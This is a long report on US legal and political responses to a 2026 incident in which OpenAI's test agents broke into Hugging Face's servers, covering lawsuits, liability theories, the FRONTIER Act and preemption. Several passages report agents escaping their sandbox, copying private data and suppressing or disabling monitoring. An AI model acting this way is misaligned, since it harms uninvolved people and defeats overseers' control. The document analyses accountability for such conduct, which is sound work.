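Zuckerberg's case against a coordinated slowdown depends on companies expecting to pay for damage their agents do, but it is far from certain that a victim in Hugging Face's position could make them pay. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its customers' private data, but American law on hacking and accidents mostly applies when a person meant to do harm or was careless. In the autumn, members of both parties in Congress proposed making it easier to sue, while a nonprofit and several public authorities tried to use existing laws.

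### Why an agent's attack fits the law badly

Computer-crime statutes usually punish people for getting into a system without permission only if they did so knowingly or on purpose. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. The agents wrote about it at length in their reasoning, but software cannot be guilty of a crime, and courts judge a company's intent by looking at the people who work for it.

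To win a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage, but does not have to prove intent. With no statutory standard, a court would have to decide what a careful developer would have done in the summer of 2026. In its defense, OpenAI can point out that its rivals' agents were also attacking outsiders.

Developers will find it harder to argue that such attacks were unforeseeable. OpenAI called the July attack "unprecedented", but no developer will be able to say that about the next one. The executives have also predicted such attacks in essays, and those warnings will count against them.

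Hugging Face would have to prove something different under each kind of law, and would get something different if it won:

| Kind of law | What Hugging Face would have to prove | What it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| California computer-crime law | OpenAI knowingly accessed its systems, or caused the access, without permission | Compensation, including the cost of checking its systems, and a court order |
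| Negligence | OpenAI was careless, and this caused the damage | Compensation, but often not for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defect in a product that OpenAI supplied caused the damage | Compensation for injury or damaged property |
| California consumer-protection law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice cost it money or property | A court order and the return of any money OpenAI took from it |
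| Strict liability | OpenAI's agents caused the damage | Compensation for whatever kinds of damage the rule covers |

The evidence that OpenAI was careless is quite good, because its staff saw warning signs in May and June and still restarted the tests. The type of loss is a harder problem, because courts often refuse to award anything for negligence when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The agents copied a lot but destroyed little or nothing, so Hugging Face's costs were probably mostly staff time and perhaps lost business. OpenAI could also try to reduce any award by arguing that whoever left the stolen credentials on the internet was partly to blame.

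Product liability holds manufacturers responsible for harm from defective goods, even harm to bystanders. It works best for things a company sells, and most of the July agents ran on a research model that was never for sale. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would write product liability for AI into federal law and allow claims for bad design and missing warnings. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the bill also covers unreasonably dangerous defects present when a system is deployed. That provision might not help someone harmed by a model that its developer only tested.

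Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places has to pay for any injuries the tiger causes, however carefully it was caged. Hugging Face would then only have to show that the agents were OpenAI's and what the attack had cost. Courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Running hundreds of hacking agents with their filters off is closer to those activities than selling a chatbot is, but without a new statute, a victim could not be sure that a court would extend the rule to running such agents.

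### What Hawley, Ohm and Trahan proposed

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the 30 September hearing and used it to argue that developers should pay for the damage their agents cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, calling this standard American legal doctrine. His examples were agents that crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, leaving customers unable to get their money. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he had invited Altman, who declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and was working with both parties on safety legislation.

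Hawley's bill is milder than his slogan. The day before the hearing, he announced plans to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act and names Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, as its other sponsor.

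Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Under that standard, Hugging Face would have to show that people at OpenAI understood the danger before they restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not. If a jury believed that, OpenAI would pay nothing for the damage it caused. The bill could still help by confirming that victims may sue over an agent's attack, and the threat of prosecution would worry executives more than having to pay damages.

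Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, went further in one respect, urging Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse reports that Ohm wanted it to apply to those who deploy an agent as well as to its developers. Because the proposal covers only the worst harms, developers would not automatically have to pay for lesser ones, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

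The limit would probably exclude Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt. But the federal government counts information technology as a critical sector, so a lawyer could try to argue that a company hosting AI models qualifies. A separate proposal from Ohm fits better. He suggested changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. The act already lets victims sue hackers, but it requires intentional access and rules out claims over negligently designed software. OpenAI's best defence would rest largely on those two restrictions.

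On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for people harmed by AI agents to sue the developers for damages. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a bill for third parties. Third parties matter here because a developer's customers can negotiate over who pays in their contracts, while Hugging Face had made no such agreement. Trahan's office called the text a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service, so she was inviting comments before formally introducing it. She sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose Republican chairman, Guthrie, had just come out in favour of a kill switch.

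Other drafts would still require proof of fault but make it easier to establish. A Senate discussion draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). By September, wider Senate negotiations also included a duty of care, as Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports. Such a duty would stop a developer from arguing that it owed nothing to a company it had no dealings with, though the victim would still have to prove carelessness.

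Most other Republicans at the hearing were more worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. A liability rule puts American developers at some disadvantage, because an American victim would struggle to collect from a company in Hangzhou. But it costs a careful developer much less than a pause would, since the developer pays only if its agents do damage.

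### The suits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant". Each of these acts would violate section 502 of California's Penal Code.

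The suit relies on a California law that took effect on 1 January. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot blame its agents, but section 502 still requires proof that OpenAI acted knowingly.

LASST tries to fill that gap with what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. What staff had seen in May gives the allegation some support. But OpenAI seems not to have known that agents had been inside Hugging Face's servers until a week after the attack ended, so the case may depend on whether a judge thinks it is enough to have known that agents sometimes escape.

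LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. Section 502 allows the owner of an attacked computer to claim damages, but LASST owns none of the computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. The group says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. That time may count as a loss, because the California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can count the time its staff spent responding to an unlawful practice, provided they were not preparing for the lawsuit.

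LASST is asking for a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through agents. If OpenAI did not knowingly cause July's attack, that order would not have covered it. But a ruling for LASST would establish that a developer can be responsible under a hacking law for what its agents do, and Hugging Face or a later victim could use that ruling to seek damages.

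OpenAI called the attack a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit". Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting, for "structural reasons" that he did not explain. Hugging Face does business across the AI industry and has asked to help inspect developers, so it may well think a long lawsuit would hurt it more than the attack did.

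On 12 November, soon after LASST's suit, four nonprofits with Whitmer among their lawyers sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length on the dangers of their products and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

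Bonta's case is stronger than LASST's in two ways. He doesn't have to show that he lost anything, because he sues for the public. He also avoids the trouble with hacking law by claiming that OpenAI misled people about its safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety of the community. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

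A nuisance claim is meant to prevent future harm, so Bonta has to show that the danger continued after July. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. None of that money would go to Hugging Face as compensation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

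Florida had sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to block development of models without independent oversight. If the court granted it, a state judge would impose something close to the embedded evaluation that Altman had voluntarily promised two weeks earlier.

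### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a similar federal law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation began that summer.

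Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that neither of the first detailed news reports named every company or said which conduct the FTC was examining. The FTC planned to request information from the companies and METR, and can issue formal demands if they do not cooperate.

The agency could challenge a company's practice as deceptive or as unfair. A practice is deceptive if the company misleads customers about something that matters to them, such as how well it controls its agents. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no larger benefit outweighs. The unfairness standard better fits the harm to people whose private datasets the agents copied from Hugging Face. They could not have avoided the attack, because they did not know that OpenAI was running the test. The agency would have to persuade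 a court that losing control of the data was a substantial injury.

Investigations of this kind can end in civil penalties, but the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can fine the company for breaking it. Such an order would still be the first legally enforceable federal control over how a developer tests its agents. Only the agency can enforce this law, so Hugging Face could not use it to sue.

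The request to METR may make developers less willing to give it the access it depends on, because whatever it sees could end up with a regulator. LASST's complaint already relies heavily on METR's report and on OpenAI's own technical report. LASST would have had much less evidence against a company that had published nothing.

### Whether strict liability would work

Strict liability would partly solve that problem. Victims would not need to prove carelessness, so an honest account of what went wrong would hurt a company less in court. Strict liability would also cover accidents that reasonable care cannot prevent. If Pachocki is right that developers can predict their systems only poorly, even a careful company will sometimes lose control of its agents. Under negligence law, the victims bear the cost of those accidents, although the company chose to run the agents and benefits from them.

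The senators who pushed for liability argued that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Liability also doesn't require officials to understand sandboxes, because the company decides which precautions are worth their cost. It usually knows more about that than a regulator would.

Blame is easy to assign in the July case because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. It is much harder to assign when a business uses an agent built on another company's model, gives it the password to its accounts, and words an instruction badly. Even in Anthropic's hacking tests, Anthropic and Irregular could each blame the other for the misunderstanding. A workable rule would let the victim collect from either party and leave them to divide the cost by contract, as builders and their subcontractors do. That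 would protect the victim, but it would also give the developer a reason to restrict how customers use its models. Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets, presumably because a developer that has to pay for mistakes would rather run the service itself.

Kahn also notes that strict liability for developers could curtail open-source development. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a dangerous user, so it would have to pay for any damage strangers did with a copy, for as long as copies existed. No university or small company could insure against that. Congress could avoid most of the harm to open-source development by making whoever runs an agent strictly liable, and the developer liable only if it was careless. Under that rule, OpenAI would still have had to pay for the damage in July. But a criminal who secretly runs a copied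 model will not pay anyone, and Altman has said that powerful open-source models will bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems".

The most serious objection is that the worst damage would be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much each year to remove the risk. But the company can lose only the $5 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. Liability would therefore give it one percent of the incentive it should have. A company worth over a trillion dollars has much more to lose, though its shares might be worth very little by the time it had to pay damages.

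Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters. Owners of nuclear reactors have to buy private cover and contribute to a common fund after an accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and federal law caps the owners' liability at that level. An insurer that has to pay for breakouts would also want to inspect the sandbox first and charge a careless company more. But the nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The threat of a lawsuit cannot replace rules that apply before damage on that scale occurs.

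Victims also need to know whom to sue, and some of this year's victims had not noticed the attack. If a company had to pay for every incident it found, it would have one more reason not to search its records, so strict liability would have to come with a duty to look for and report incidents.

Even with such a duty, the breakouts of 2026 would have cost the companies little. Hugging Face's losses were probably small relative to OpenAI's size. Ordinary compensation covers only the harm this swarm caused, while Amodei and Cotra worry mainly about what a stronger one could do. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in such cases, so that a developer also pays something for the catastrophe it risked. A jury would then have to estimate how likely that catastrophe was, which Amodei, Zuckerberg and Trump disagree about.

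## Whether federal law should override state law

California's suit against OpenAI depends on state law, and the only American safety rules written specifically for frontier developers are also state laws. Many members of Congress would accept federal audits, incident reports and even a power to stop a dangerous model. They disagree about whether the same bill should prevent states from making their own rules.

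Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even where a company could obey both sets of rules. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can instead let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, as it does with the minimum wage. A member of Congress who supports every requirement a bill places on AI developers may therefore still vote against it because it limits the states' power to regulate, while another may refuse to vote for any new federal rules unless they replace the state rules.

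### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers.

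For a risk to count as catastrophic, the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) would have to come from a single incident. The model would also have to do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
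- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then matched most of the text, including the threshold, to California's law. New York has a shorter reporting deadline than California and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

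California's law mostly makes a company's own promises enforceable. It doesn't set a safety standard for models, require an outside audit, or let the state stop a release. Anthropic supported all three states' bills, but by June it had concluded that transparency rules were no longer enough, as The Decoder reported.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main bill in the House is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

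- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
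- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by Commerce, to assess its safeguards continuously and report at least every six months.

The licensed assessors would have a much stronger position than the evaluators now at OpenAI. The developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff, including for models it uses only internally. It could impose only narrow security rules, and the assessors' report would have to describe any serious limits on what they could see. The developer would still choose which licensed assessor to use.

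The assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Without a settled way to measure that risk, two honest assessors could easily reach opposite answers.

The bill is stricter than California's law on incidents. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, and it covers models in internal use. If OpenAI's staff had understood around 26 May that agents were using the package store to reach the internet, the company would arguably have had to report it before the end of the month. OpenAI could have disputed this, because the bill doesn't define loss of control.

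A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike Lieu's kill-switch bill, it would not require an incident first. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company could ask Commerce for a hearing, but courts could hear only constitutional claims until the secretary made the order final. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

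No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule is meant to keep the government to one procedure, but it might not have prevented the export order against Anthropic in June. Officials cited a possible jailbreak as the reason for that order, and they could have argued that they were acting on a ground other than imminent catastrophic risk.

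### Which state laws it would displace

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

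States could still enforce laws protecting children, rules for people who use AI, rules for their own governments' use of AI, and general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could therefore continue. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because Section 9 covers what developers disclose but not what their employees do.

The clause is narrower than many people arguing about it suggest, because it does not mention rules on how a developer must build or contain a model. A state could probably still require a sealed sandbox or a working shutdown switch, although a developer might argue in court that such a rule interfered with the federal scheme. But without power over disclosure and auditing, the state would struggle to check whether developers were complying.

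The clause covers more incidents than the federal reporting duty that would replace the state rules. Developers would have to report only critical safety incidents to the federal government, but states could not require reports on any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Illinois, for example, could not make developers report cases like the false homicide tip in Philadelphia, and the federal government would probably not hear about them either.

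The word "new" could also let California argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligations because it was already in force when Congress acted. The sponsors clearly intend the bill to override existing laws too, and its ban on enforcing state laws supports that reading, but one more phrase would remove the ambiguity.

If the sponsors' reading is right, the bill would stop states from enforcing their rules before many of the federal duties begin, because Section 9 has no delayed start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states would have to stop enforcement that day. Commerce would have until 28 August to set up its channel for incident reports, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish their safety frameworks. Licensed assessors would come later still. For some months, developers would have fewer enforceable duties than they have now. Congress could easily fix this by overriding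 each state rule only when its federal replacement takes effect.

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June had a different safeguard. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress would then have had to renew the override or let states regulate again. Section 9 of the July bill has no expiry date.

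A national rule might also come through a Senate bill. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have reportedly been negotiating one, but Hashim and Irwin wrote on 9 October that a deal appeared to be a long way off. Press reports in September on the Senate's wider talks mentioned a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models. It is not publicly known which state laws, if any, Thune and Klobuchar's bill would override.

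### The case for one national rule

Obernolte wants to give developers "clear rules of the road", and he and his co-sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in one large state can in practice apply even in states whose voters had no say in it. Federal agencies can also run classified tests that no state could.

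So far, complying with differing state laws is not very costly. California and New York define catastrophe in nearly the same way, and a company that reports every incident within New York's deadline will also meet California's ordinary deadline. The developers with the heaviest duties have revenues of at least hundreds of millions of dollars, so filing a second copy of a report will not slow them down much.

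Preemption makes more sense for auditing than for simple disclosure, because differing state laws would be much more burdensome if states started requiring audits. Three states might license three sets of evaluators, each with its own methods and demands for access to a company's systems, and there are already too few qualified evaluators for that. One state might even require a company to publish test results that another wanted it to keep secret.

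There is also a political argument for preemption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that there would be "no compromise" unless Senator Cantwell got serious about preempting state regulation of frontier models, according to Hashim and Irwin. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so her view matters more than most. If Thierer is right, a bill without preemption will fail, and California will keep SB 53, but nobody will get licensed assessors or a lawful way to stop a model. Supporters of strong regulation would then have to compare the FRONTIER Act with existing state laws, and on paper the Act requires much more.

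### The case against

Opponents fear that Congress will take away the states' power to regulate AI, pass only a weak federal law, and then not return to the subject for years. Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". That was before the breakouts came to light, and several states have become more ambitious since. A compromise that looked reasonable in June could override stronger state laws if Congress passed it in 2027.

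The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. But the under secretary could raise, not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

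The FRONTIER Act also borrows much of its content from state laws. It takes its definition of catastrophe almost word for word from California and its 72-hour deadline from New York. If Congress had overridden state AI laws two years ago, Obernolte and Trahan would have had much less state law to draw on.

A national rule also depends on the administration that enforces it. Trump's White House has so far preferred promises that are only "morally binding". Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who had signed up could sue, which would protect against a passive federal government. But if the US attorney general sued first, or stepped in later over the same violations, the states' cases would have to wait. A weak federal case could therefore delay a state that wanted to enforce the law more aggressively.

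Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, the House Democrats behind the proposed AI agency, said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption clause. Cantwell's framework for constant oversight does not mention preemption, which leaves state laws in place where they do not conflict with federal ones but does not expressly protect them. Some of the Democratic opposition is also about procedure, which a better preemption clause would not address. Hashim and Irwin report that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them.

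### OpenAI's position

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state legislation that "strengthens the broader AI safety ecosystem", ABC News reported. It can do both if the federal law sets minimum requirements and lets states add to them. If the federal law replaces state rules on testing and reporting, OpenAI will have much less state legislation to support. The wording of the promise also leaves OpenAI to decide which state bills qualify.

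Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, has accused OpenAI of wanting to block the states from regulating AI. The company's record provides some support for the accusation. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that prefers a national standard to state rules and has campaigned against Bores.

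Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI's position may have changed, since it now asks for binding federal rules and did not in 2025. But a company can want a serious federal law and also want it to override state law, so OpenAI's support for federal rules does not disprove Bores's charge. Its response to a federal bill that left SB 53 in force would be better evidence.

### Anthropic's draft bill

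In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should not override state law unless it also enacted a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing. It also said that any preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says an Anthropic spokesperson described the draft as representing the June proposals. Many who had trusted Anthropic to push for tough rules thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

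| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None required | Annual audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | Evaluators who register with Commerce but need no licence |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No such power | Order by the commerce secretary | Court order at Commerce's request |
| Who could tighten the rules | State legislature | Commerce, within limits, or Congress | Congress |
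| State frontier AI laws | Not applicable | Overrides them on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Overrides them in the same areas, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

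The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft contains no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry", as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected to the unlicensed evaluators, whom he expected to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

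That objection is especially damaging because it applies Anthropic's own standard. In June the company wanted the government to authorise and inspect private testers. The draft let testers certify themselves, which made it weaker than the June framework, so by Anthropic's condition it should not have overridden state law. The draft also gave Commerce no way to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, Congress would have had to pass a new act every time the rules became outdated. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

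Anthropic has good reason to be cautious about the power to block models. The June order kept its two best models off the market for 19 days, and under the FRONTIER Act a provisional order could last more than twice as long before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported it. Anthropic's draft would have protected companies from a repeat of June, but it could have left a dangerous model online during litigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. Letting Commerce act at once but requiring a judge to review the order within a few days would address much of both concerns.

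Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. He said the draft had taken its threshold of 50 casualties directly from California law, and that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability. This is accurate, but in California the number helps determine which risks a company has to plan for and report, while in Anthropic's draft it would determine when the government may act. A model likely to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers for its emergency orders, so critics of the threshold ought to object to that bill as well. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

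He conceded more on preemption. He said Anthropic's wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it to show that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said Anthropic included the clause to try to win the votes of some members of Congress who have "deep reservations" about any bill that does not limit regulation somewhere. He conceded less on blocking models, saying the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but he still wanted a court to decide.

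Amodei distanced himself further on 7 December. He said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond what he intended when congressional offices asked for legislative language reflecting Anthropic's approach, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That may explain why the draft fell short of the June framework. But the offices had received the text in response to their request, and they had no way of knowing that he had not read it.

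## Why Congress had not agreed by the end of 2026

Anthropic included preemption in its draft to win votes from members of Congress who would otherwise reject new federal rules, but the people who wanted those rules most stopped trusting the company because of the clause. Preemption was the hardest point to settle in the autumn. Both parties were also divided internally over how far the rules should go, Congress was seldom in session, and Trump could veto any bill it passed.

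### Divisions inside the parties

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Mike Johnson told CNN that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, a fellow Republican, had called for a special session on AI, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). However, Basu reports that Johnson offered to recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution".

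Several Republicans wanted action but disagreed about what to do. Obernolte wanted audits and a national rule, and Hawley wanted lawsuits. Moran wanted a government kill switch, while John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted one that the companies would control. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Because they had not united behind a bill, Johnson could turn each of them down separately. The party was already divided before the breakouts. In March, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the White House's legislative framework was exposing divisions within an apparent Republican consensus.

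Democrats agreed the matter was urgent. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to make AI a priority, and former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to do the same. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. In their appeal, quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), they conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate the technology.

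Members of Congress disagreed widely about AI safeguards. Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Others wanted tougher safety reviews or a duty to report catastrophic risks. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked OpenAI to open its models to federal reviewers.

The Democrats who preferred moderate rules could not agree on the FRONTIER Act, the moderate bill that already had Republican sponsors, because of its preemption clause and because Trahan had bypassed the party's leaders. Their disagreement was probably a bigger obstacle than the wide gap between a ban and a reporting rule, since people who want a ban can still vote for a reporting rule as a first step. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) shows that the division among Democrats had started by early June, when a leading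 House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft.

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips, and the threat of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. "Warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have," he said, and he accused the administration of looking the other way. The request made sense, since the White House had not published its testing framework. His whole party could support it, and it spared him from choosing between a ban and a reporting rule. But as minority leader he had no power to require the briefing.

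### Four days and many committees

The House was in recess for most of the 15 weeks between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and the election on 3 November. When it returned from its summer recess, it had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign. *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026) reported that they would be away until mid-November. The Senate stayed until the end of September, but by then the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

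A bill normally goes through committee, debate and a vote in each chamber. Kennedy planned to speed up his kill-switch bill by asking the Senate on 16 September for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. He was unsure whether anyone would object. Even with consent, the bill would have needed to pass the House, which was about to leave. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Kennedy as saying that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session, when the old Congress still sits between the election and January.

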